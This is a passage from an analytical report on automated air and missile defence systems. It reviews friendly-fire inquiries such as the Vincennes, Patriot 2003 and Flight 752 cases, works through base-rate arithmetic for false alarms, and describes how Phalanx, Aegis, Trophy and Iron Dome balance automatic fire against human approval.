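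People's decisions also depend on what they hear about a machine's reliability. Some participants in the aircraft test were told that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds after the first description and 4.6 per cent after the second, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The choice of description made little difference to the matched members of the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets had learned to match their trust to the evidence.

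That habit is sensible only if the description is true. In this experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the one described as untested, so cadets who believed the label were misled. A crew reading a manufacturer's claim about new identification software is in a similar position unless someone independent has measured the software's error rate in conditions like the crew's own.

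Accurate figures for an aid's reliability do seem to help people use it. In an experiment that Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands reported in 2009, people playing riflemen used an imperfect aid that labelled soldiers as "friend" or "unknown". A soldier labelled "unknown" could be an enemy, or a friend whose equipment had failed to reply. People who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their reliance on it better than people who had to work that out for themselves.

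Designers could also follow the order used in the aircraft test and show the machine's classification only after the operator has made one. That would force the operator to look at the evidence, and a disagreement between the two would show that something needed checking. This would take perhaps ten seconds per target. A crew with 78 seconds to deal with one subsonic missile could fit that in, but an operator with 85 seconds to judge 20 drones would run out of time.

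## Investigations: wrong shoot-downs and failures to fire

Crews in combat have sometimes shot down the wrong aircraft even though they had minutes to identify it and the correct data on a screen. The best-documented case prompted the US Navy's research on stress. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

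### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. His team had the tapes on which the ship's Aegis system recorded its radar data and many of the buttons its operators pressed, so they could compare what the equipment showed with what the crew remembered seeing (Fogarty, 1988, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*).

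The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. One of the ship's two guns jammed during the fight, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

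The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its air corridor and kept transmitting the code the airport had assigned it. Before Captain Will Rogers fired, his officers told him it was an F-14 descending towards the ship.

The F-14 report came from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a radio query and receives a code in reply. An operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but Aegis never recorded that code from the airliner. Investigators thought the operator had probably aimed his query at the airport when the airliner took off and left it there as the plane flew on. Radar conditions over the water that day could have allowed the ship to receive a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

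The report of a descent is harder to explain. When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a crew member responsible for tactical information began calling out over the internal circuit that it was losing height. His own console would have shown it climbing. Three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and the large screens Rogers was using could not show height. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure what is happening rejects data that does not fit.

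A mix-up of track numbers may also have contributed. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then adopted 4131, which another American ship was using. A British ship's data link later attached 4474 to a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 to 450 knots that two of the Vincennes' crew remembered. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots. But the friendly aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and the two crew members remembered a height below 8,000 feet.

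#### How much time Rogers had

About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missiles' impact. Fogarty calculated that Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought Rogers effectively had less than a minute, because he was focused mostly on the gunboats until the aircraft was within ten miles.

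Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and they had agreed. At 20 miles he held fire because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he would have expected from an attacker. He fired when it was about ten miles away. Waiting gave him roughly another minute and a half, but the most alarming new information he received in that time was false.

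Two senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. The first mention of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive, since the aircraft was also ignoring warnings and flying straight at the ship. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

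The crew were slow as well as wrong. The officer responsible for assigning a weapon repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. The first missile left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the firing key, though the launching equipment may have needed part of that time. Such a delay could be fatal against the supersonic missile in the earlier calculation, which leaves 21 seconds for a decision.

#### What an automatic system would have done

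Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. That is good evidence for trusting a machine to measure altitude and record a transponder code, but weaker evidence for trusting it to decide whether to fire, because, as Crowe pointed out, nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify a type of aircraft.

Whether a fully automatic Aegis would have shot down the airliner depends on the rule its crew had given it. American forces in the Gulf had guidance to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". If a rule had let Aegis fire on any such track that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles, it would have destroyed the airliner about a minute and a half sooner than the crew did. A rule that required a descent or a military code might have spared it, since the recorded data showed neither. Crist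 ordered the guidance on tracks from Iran corrected.

The US military was investigating itself, without the airliner's flight recorders, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. These limits weaken the inquiry's judgements about blame more than its account of what Aegis displayed, which investigators took from the tapes and checked against testimony from the frigate USS Sides. One sailor on the Sides recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian pilgrimage flight.

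### Patriot's automatic mode

The Vincennes crew distorted correct data from a machine, but in the 2003 invasion of Iraq the US Army's Patriot system gave its crews false targets, and it killed three allied airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the accidents. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In *semi-automatic* mode, a form of approval per target, the computer helps the crew to classify targets but does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In *automatic* mode, a form of supervised automatic fire, it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

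Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and commanders under such an attack would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning it handles ambiguous cases badly, and says the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

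When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed course in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot faced ballistic missiles that came too fast for people to approve each step. Hawley thinks the Army then became complacent, cutting crews' experience and training. Exercises also provided warnings. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000, and that simulated engagements of friendly forces occurred again in an exercise in April 2002.

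#### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, estimates that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

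Several failures had to coincide. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types used worldwide instead of the few Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave its crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to headquarters, not that it fired automatically.

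The British investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. That training would have made sense against a real anti-radiation missile, which could have killed them while they waited, but reacting quickly to the Tornado made the accident more likely. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and confirmed that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence (Caplin (2004)).

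Investigators could trace the classification to criteria that people had written. ARI considers this an important difference between older systems such as Patriot and machine-learning systems, whose rules nobody writes down. Even so, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that investigators often had too little data to establish exactly what had failed in the Patriot accidents.

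#### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shoot-down, commanders wanted a second check before any engagement. They kept the computers in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's air defence ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, by which he meant that they should prepare to fire. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. There was no missile to hit, but Hawley believes the interceptor's own radar seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot was killed.

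Nobody deliberately decided to fire. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The human check depended on him remembering how two settings worked together, which is a poor design for a check he might have to make in seconds. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

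The Air Force, which controlled Patriot engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without specific approval for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so the rule did no harm, but it could easily have led to deaths. This is the clearest case in these inquiries of target-by-target approval being too slow for the threat, and the delay would have come from consulting another headquarters.

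#### What the reviewers recommended

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were clear successes, the ninth was probably a success, and none of the missiles did any damage. The Board blamed the accidents on unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

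Hawley agrees that crews should accept that the system can be wrong, but he doubts that adding an operator is enough. If the crew lacks the skill to question an automatic system, the system is in practice fully automatic. Even well-trained people are bad at watching for rare mistakes, as the laboratory studies also found. Hawley does accept near-autonomous fire against a saturation attack of ballistic missiles, where operators who intervened too often could stop the system from coping. He objects to using that mode in conditions it was not designed for.

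### Why a very accurate system can mostly be wrong

In 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine missiles. That is about 4,560 friendly flights for each enemy missile, though the Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 to one. With so few real targets, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

Let *R* be the number of friendly flights per hostile missile, *f* the chance that the system marks a friendly flight as hostile, and *d* the chance that it recognises a real missile. Then:

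false targets per real target recognised = R × f / d

share of alarms that are real = d / (d + R × f)

If R is 4,000, f is 0.1 per cent and d is 100 per cent, the system raises four false alarms for every correct one. Four-fifths of the objects it marks as hostile are therefore friendly, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly. This is the base-rate problem, which also explains why most positive results from a good test for a rare disease can be false.

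The table applies the formula to the 2003 figures, assuming that the system recognised all nine missiles.

| Errors per friendly flight | False targets in 41,000 flights | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | about 4 | 69% |
| 0.005% (roughly the actual result) | 2 | 82% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 96% |

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. That is about a twentieth of a 0.1 per cent error rate, but two of its 11 engagements still hit the wrong target. At the Board's ratio of flights to real targets, limiting the system to one false target for every ten real ones would allow at most one error in 40,000 flights.

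The calculation is only a rough guide. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed within view of several. The Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was far lower than the rate per flight. The observations are also not independent, since an aircraft with broken IFF will fail to answer every battery it passes. The F/A-18 shoot-down fits the formula least well, because the false track came from radar interference. The risk of that error may depend more on how many radars are operating close together than on how many aircraft are flying.

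The ratio can also change within minutes. Suppose 50 missiles arrive while 100 friendly aircraft are in the area. R is then two, and at an error rate of 0.1 per cent the system would mark a friendly aircraft as hostile in about one such attack in ten. Most commanders would accept that risk if the alternative were to let missiles through. If they kept the same setting through a quiet month with 41,000 friendly flights, they could expect the system to mark 41 of them as hostile.

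This weakens the objection that automatic fire is too inaccurate for a saturation attack, because real targets are then common. It also weakens the case for leaving automatic fire on at other times. When alarms are rare, an operator has only one target to check at a time and enough attention to check it. If the operator rejected nine out of ten false targets, the number fired on would fall from four per real missile to 0.4. To do that, the operator would need evidence the machine has not already used, such as a flight schedule or a call to the airfield, and enough time to get it. A standing authorisation could therefore allow automatic fire only during a large attack.

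### Ukraine International flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner a few minutes after takeoff, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq hours earlier, and its forces were expecting retaliation. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

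Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that, before those ten seconds began, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator fired without the approval his orders required, then fired again about 30 seconds later.

The operator did not know which way the airliner was flying, and that mistake caused both the misidentification and the ten-second deadline. If the airliner was not attacking anything, he did not need to stop it and could have taken all the time he needed.

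An automatic system using the same radar would have had the same wrong bearing. It might have done better if its rules had also used height and speed, because rotating a radar picture changes neither, and the airliner was climbing through several thousand feet. A machine that checked each track against the airport's departures might also have detected that one airliner was missing from its expected route while an unknown object had appeared elsewhere, though a person with a working telephone could have made the same check.

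Iran was investigating its own forces, so its account deserves some caution. A Canadian forensic team reported in 2021 that it found no evidence of a planned attack on the airliner, but blamed the recklessness and incompetence of Iranian officials. They had left the airspace open to civilian flights while their air defences were on high alert. Closing the airport for the night would have kept airliners off the operator's screen, whether he or a machine decided when to fire.

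### Two recent cases

USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser's crew, who had been dealing with Houthi drones and missiles, mistook the returning jet for an anti-ship missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. In a report released a year later, US Navy investigators criticised the captain's decision and found problems with identification equipment, training and coordination between the ships.

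Michael Riley faced the same problem on HMS Gloucester in 1991, but he judged correctly. Both crews had to act quickly, but firing sooner would have helped only Gloucester's. Better information about which aircraft were due back would have been more useful on Gettysburg, and either an operator or an automatic system could have used it.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were reported lost to friendly fire over Kuwait. The US military attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that all six airmen had survived. Air defences can include fighter pilots as well as missile batteries, so it is unclear from that description whether a person or a machine misidentified the jets, or how long either had to decide. Until investigators establish this, the losses are evidence of little more than the danger of a crowded sky during an attack.

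### When defenders did not fire

The US Navy's inquiry into the 1987 attack on USS Stark found that the crew had known about the Iraqi warplane long before its missiles hit the ship, although Captain Glenn Brindel said that he had almost no warning of the missiles. An American radar aircraft had followed the warplane since shortly after takeoff, and the Stark had received its track roughly an hour before the attack.

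The crew correctly identified the aircraft as Iraqi but spent most of the available time assuming it was not a threat, because Iraqi pilots regularly flew through the area to attack ships trading with Iran. Nobody on board detected the missiles on radar after launch. The investigators concluded that the rules of engagement had allowed Brindel to warn the pilot and defend the ship without waiting for the first hit.

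Automatic fire might have saved the Stark, because the ship's Phalanx could have reacted in the last seconds if it had a clear view of the missiles. This case best supports automatic defence, although a standing authorisation given that evening would have been enough. The Jarrett's accident four years later showed that Brindel had a fair reason for keeping the gun in manual.

The attack on the Stark also influenced the decision to fire aboard the Vincennes. The Stark's captain had lost 37 of his crew because he did not fire, and revised rules then made clear to American commanders that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Fourteen months after the attack, Captain Rogers of the Vincennes fired in the same waters and killed 290 people. Fogarty listed the Stark among the factors behind Rogers's decision. Each kind of mistake makes the other more likely, since officers naturally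 prepare for the last disaster. Past disasters can also affect an automatic system through the people who set its firing threshold.

In January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. Early reports suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. According to later reports of the military's initial findings, the defenders never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low, and the base had electronic jammers but no weapon that could shoot it down.

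If the later account is right, the defenders had no opportunity to fire, and removing the operator from the decision would not have changed the outcome. Under the early account, the operators could have stopped the attacking drone but let it through because it resembled a friendly one. An automatic system would then have needed a way to tell the two drones apart.

### Slow decisions and wrong ones

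The table sorts the better-documented cases by what went wrong. Its last column assumes the same sensors and the same classification.

| Case | What mainly went wrong | Would faster or automatic fire have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread correct data about an airliner | No; it might have fired sooner or held fire, depending on its rule |
| Tornado, 2003 | Computer classified a jet as a missile and the crew trusted it | No; waiting would probably have helped |
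| F/A-18, 2003 | False track, then an unintended automatic launch | No; automatic fire was part of the cause |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned radar made an airliner seem to approach | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Crew mistook a returning jet for a missile | No |
| Stark, 1987 | Crew did not recognise the threat and acted too late | Possibly, in the last few seconds |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Defenders apparently did not detect the drone | No |

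Only the Stark's crew clearly lost the chance to stop a real weapon by acting too late, and most of their delay came from misjudging the pilot's intentions. In the wrong shoot-downs, people or machines fired quickly enough at something they should have left alone. Time pressure contributed to several of these mistakes. Given another five minutes, Rogers might have checked the height himself and the Tornado would probably have stopped looking like a missile, but a faster decision would not have helped in either case.

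A person is not necessarily the safer choice. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg misidentified aircraft, and people misidentify targets in other kinds of fighting too. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, found that misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. A machine that reliably combined height, speed, IFF replies and flight schedules could prevent some of these mistakes by identifying aircraft better, even if a person still approved the shot.

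The table also cannot show how often automatic fire succeeds or how often slow approval loses a ship. Military inquiries usually begin after someone has died or an aircraft is missing, so a sample of them contains mostly failures. HMS Gloucester's engagement in 1991 and USS Carney's engagements in 2023 and 2024 went well, and the nine successful Patriot interceptions take up only a paragraph in the Board's summary. The table also leaves out near misses. Hawley mentions reports from 1991 that Patriot's automatic mode had nearly fired on friendly aircraft, but these were anecdotes, and there was no wreckage to investigate.

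## Systems in service: where defence is already automatic

Inquiries cover the engagements that went wrong, but automatic defences have also served for long periods on warships, tanks and bases with few incidents to investigate. The limits crews set on them may explain part of that record.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. That is more than twice Michael Horowitz's figure of about 40 militaries, probably because SIPRI also counted systems that need a person's approval to fire. Engineers at Bell Laboratories and MIT developed the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, traces the US military's wider move towards automated air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa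 in 1945. Radars and computers have improved enormously since then, but most systems still identify a threat by its speed and path.

### Ships: Phalanx and Aegis

A Phalanx mount has its own search radar, tracking radar, computer and gun, so it can fight without help from the rest of the ship. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, sets out how the original model works. The search radar picks up an object about ten nautical miles away, and the computer applies three tests:

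1. Is the object getting closer?
2. Could its course bring it to the ship?
3. Is its speed between a set minimum and maximum?

The computer discards anything that fails. If an object passes, the tracking radar locks on at about five miles and the gun opens fire at about two. The radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring them together. When the target vanishes from the radar, or breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction, the gun stops firing and turns to the next target.

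None of the three tests establishes whose aircraft is approaching. Phalanx does not read friend-or-foe (IFF) replies, so a friendly jet flying towards the ship at the right speed can pass them all. The crew has to prevent that beforehand by choosing when to switch the gun on, and it can also adjust the speed limits. SIPRI reports that crews also generally give air defence systems the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

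The crew also chooses between two modes. In automatic mode, the gun fires by itself and an operator can break off the engagement. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and the operator presses the button.

The table shows how much time a person has in each mode. The slower missile flies at 1,100 km/h, roughly the speed of Houthi cruise missiles according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). The faster is the supersonic missile from the earlier calculations.

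| Missile's distance | What happens | Time to impact at 306 m/s | Time to impact at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | Search radar starts a track | 61 s | 21 s |
| 5 nautical miles | Tracking radar locks on | 30 s | 10 s |
| 2 nautical miles | Gun opens fire | 12 s | 4 s |
| 1.5 km | Bullets reach their effective range | 5 s | under 2 s |

Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, that the Navy created these weapons for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". Aiming does have to be faster than a person, because nobody could correct a stream of 75 bullets a second by hand, but it is less clear that the decision to fire does. An operator in manual mode has about 18 seconds between lock-on and opening fire against the slower missile, and about six against the faster one. Either is enough time to press a button, but identifying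 an unclear contact would be hard in 18 seconds and probably impossible in six.

A veto is less useful than those figures suggest if the operator starts to react only when the gun fires. If the operator took 2.7 seconds to press the stop button, the average time drivers took to respond in the takeover experiments, the gun would fire about 200 rounds first.

#### USS Gravely

The best-known recent use of Phalanx was in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the region, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot down a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile at about 11:30 p.m., but did not say which weapon the ship had used. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a senior defence official then confirmed that Phalanx had destroyed the missile less than a nautical mile from the ship. At the speed Tollast gives,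 that was about six seconds from impact. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes a CNN report that American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, which would be more than 40 seconds from impact.

Army Recognition's *Phalanx close-in weapon system proves critical efficiency in shielding U.S. warships* reports that the gun "activated autonomously". That is plausible with so little time left, but the official confirmed only which weapon was used, so an operator may have fired it in manual mode.

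It is also unclear why the missile got so close, which matters more for the argument about speed. The official declined to explain. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Navy Times that the missile may have flown too low for the ship to detect it early, or that Gravely may have fired at it with its five-inch gun and missed. Neither explanation involves a slow decision. It was also unclear whether the ship had tried a medium-range missile. Gravely would be a case for automating the longer-range weapons too if the crew hesitated over using them, but if the radar detected the missile late, the automatic gun made up for a shortage of warning.

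#### The automatic settings of Aegis

Aegis controls weapons with a much longer range, and its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. Its crews have to be more selective about what they automate. On American warships, crews do this with preset rules, or "doctrine", of the kind Ousborne recommended. eMilSpec's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats.

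Under a rule of this kind, the system might engage any track that is inbound, faster than 400 knots, below 500 feet and within 15 miles, provided that it comes from the north and has given no friendly IFF reply (the numbers are invented). Each condition protects somebody, since the minimum speed excludes helicopters, the maximum height excludes airliners, and the restriction to the north excludes jets returning to a carrier in the south. An officer can check such a rule line by line in the afternoon and work out what the system would do that night.

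SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The commander decides when to turn it on and can stop it at any time. In the two worst known mistakes by Aegis ships, those of the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024, the crew decided to fire. This doesn't prove that the automatic mode is safer, because crews use it for a narrower and easier class of target.

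#### Phalanx accidents

On 11 October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx during an exercise in the Atlantic and hit another American ship, the USS Iwo Jima. The rounds killed the Iwo Jima's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor. By the usual account, the gun had already hit its target drone and then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea, with the Iwo Jima behind it. If so, the computer probably worked as designed, because a falling drone can still approach at a speed within the limits, and none of the three tests checks what is behind the target.

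On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it west of Hawaii. The ship's gun had locked on to the jet instead of the target. An American spokesman said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the jet was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots under clear skies, and that both airmen ejected safely. Early suspicion fell on a mechanical fault, but the Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that Japanese investigators blamed the gunnery officer, who ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who did not notice the mistake.

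NavWeaps adds that the gun was under manual control, so an officer had to approve each target. That approval failed as a safeguard because the radar selected the wrong object and the officer approved the shot without checking.

In the third well-known accident, in 1991, the Jarrett fired a burst at a chaff cloud and four of the rounds struck the Missouri, which was about 5 km away according to NavWeaps. That is more than three times the gun's effective range, but the bullets can fly up to 5.5 km. The area a crew must keep clear is therefore about 14 times as large as the area in which the gun can reliably hit a missile. The Iwo Jima and the Missouri were both hit even though neither the gun nor its crew had targeted them.

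Two dozen navies use the gun, which has had three accidents in more than four decades. Judging whether that is a good record would require an error rate, and to calculate one, someone would need to know how many hours the guns had spent in automatic mode and how many friendly aircraft had flown towards them in that time.

### Armoured vehicles: Trophy

Active protection systems defend tanks and other vehicles against rockets and anti-tank missiles. The Israeli system Trophy is the best known. Sensors on the vehicle detect an incoming projectile, a computer uses its speed and path to classify it, and the system fires at it just before it arrives. Some models fire small rockets, and others fire something closer to a shotgun blast. Trophy can also calculate where the shooter is.

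All 17 models that SIPRI examined were designed to fire without human involvement, because there is far too little time for anyone to authorise or even supervise the shot. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond needs only ten metres. Those distances must allow for more than reaction time, since a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds.

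The crew can override Trophy or shut it down, but they cannot veto a particular shot, because the engagement is over before anyone in the tank knows it has begun. In practice the system is fully automatic under a standing authorisation, yet it has caused much less argument than weapons that attack people.

That may be because a mistake about the target does little harm. If Trophy fires at something harmless, it wastes one shot. The danger is to people standing beside the tank, and it is just as great when the system identifies its target correctly. According to SIPRI, the United States held off buying such systems partly because of the risk to civilians and friendly troops. The US Army has since fitted Trophy to some of its Abrams tanks. A commander can deal with the risk to people nearby only in advance, by keeping infantry at a distance or leaving the system off when soldiers have to be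 close.

Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014 and reported far fewer vehicle losses than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in other ways, so Trophy can't account for the whole reduction. SIPRI mentions reports that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in 2014. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if the remote operator loses contact. Its designers evidently preferred losing a vehicle to leaving the system firing with nobody able to switch it off.

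### Rockets and mortars: land-based Phalanx and Iron Dome

Most mortar bombs and simple rockets have no guidance, so their flight time follows from how far they travel. If a shell leaves the ground at 45 degrees and air resistance is ignored, a range of *R* metres takes

flight time ≈ √(2R/g) seconds

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A bomb fired from 2 km away takes about 20 seconds to land, one from 5 km about 32, and a rocket from 10 km about 45. A flatter shot arrives sooner. The people underneath get less warning than this because a radar has to detect the launch and work out where the projectile is going. Israeli civil defence tells residents of Sderot, a town beside the Gaza Strip, that they have about 15 seconds to reach shelter.

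The US Army adapted Phalanx for this task and sent the first guns to Iraq in the summer of 2005. NavWeaps reports that more than 30 were protecting bases in the region by 2008. The land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight if they miss, because on land, unlike at sea, live ammunition could come down on friendly troops or the surrounding area.

A bomb fired from 5 km away comes down at about 220 metres per second and covers the last 1.5 km in seven seconds. The gun has roughly that long to stop it if its effective range is similar to the naval version's. The bomb is in the air for much longer, though, and its path hardly changes after launch. If the radar tracks it early, an operator could have perhaps 15 seconds to approve the shot before the gun must fire. SIPRI assumed in 2017 that close-in weapons usually run under supervised automatic fire because they are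 the last line of defence.

A spokesman for the manufacturer, Raytheon, said by 2008 that the gun had defeated 105 attacks. The figure leaves out attacks that got through, so it can't be used as a success rate.

#### Ignoring the rockets that will miss

Israel's Iron Dome fires guided interceptors, which cost much more than bullets, so it does not fire at rockets that will land on empty ground. Radar tracks the first part of a rocket's arc, and a computer projects the rest and compares the landing point with the places Israel wants to protect. If 60 out of 100 rockets were heading for fields, the system would have only 40 targets, so this rule helps against saturation as well as cost.

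The prediction has to be accurate. A rocket's range is proportional to the square of its speed when it starts to coast, so a 1 per cent error in that speed moves the predicted landing point by about 2 per cent of the range. At a range of 10 km, that is 200 metres, and a rocket predicted to land in an orchard could hit a school. The computer can improve its estimate by tracking the rocket for longer, but that leaves less time to intercept it. Alternatively, whoever sets up the system can draw a wider margin around each town, but the system will then fire some interceptors at rockets that would have missed.

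Somebody must decide in advance which areas count as empty. A field with farm workers in it at harvest may look the same on the map as a field in winter. The map is a standing authorisation that also covers when not to fire.

SIPRI reports that Iron Dome can either require an operator to approve each target or fire automatically under an operator's supervision. The choice depends on the type of threat and how close it is, though SIPRI warned that it had too little information to compare countries' rules in detail. Both modes are feasible when a rocket has a long flight, but if it is fired from 2 km away, the operator would have to approve the target within a few seconds of detection.

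In March 2018 Iron Dome mistook machine-gun fire from Gaza for rockets and launched a volley of interceptors at it. The Israeli military blamed overly sensitive settings. The mistake wasted expensive missiles and sent people to shelters, but mistaking a helicopter for a rocket could have killed the people on board.

### Guns, lasers and interceptors against drones

Many of the newer counter-drone weapons build on older ones. The U.S. Navy says the current Phalanx has a camera and can engage helicopters, small boats and drones as well as missiles. Kunstmann reports that the Navy has also put lasers on the Phalanx mount. Other systems launch a small missile or another drone. All of these systems use radar, radio receivers or cameras to find an object, and software to track and classify it. They then either recommend firing or fire automatically.

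How useful a supervisor's veto is depends heavily on the weapon. Bullets arrive in a second or two, and nobody can call them back. A laser typically has to stay on one spot for seconds to burn through, so an operator who sees a mistake in time can turn it off before the target falls. An interceptor drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 30 seconds to reach a target 1.5 km away, and a supervisor with a working radio link can recall it during most of that time. A commander who wants a real veto could therefore choose a slower weapon, if the attackers are also slow.

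Guns can also run out of ammunition in a mass attack. The current Phalanx carries 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire. If each drone took a three-second burst, the gun would be empty after six or seven drones, and it would reach that point faster under automatic fire.

#### What officers and companies say about approval

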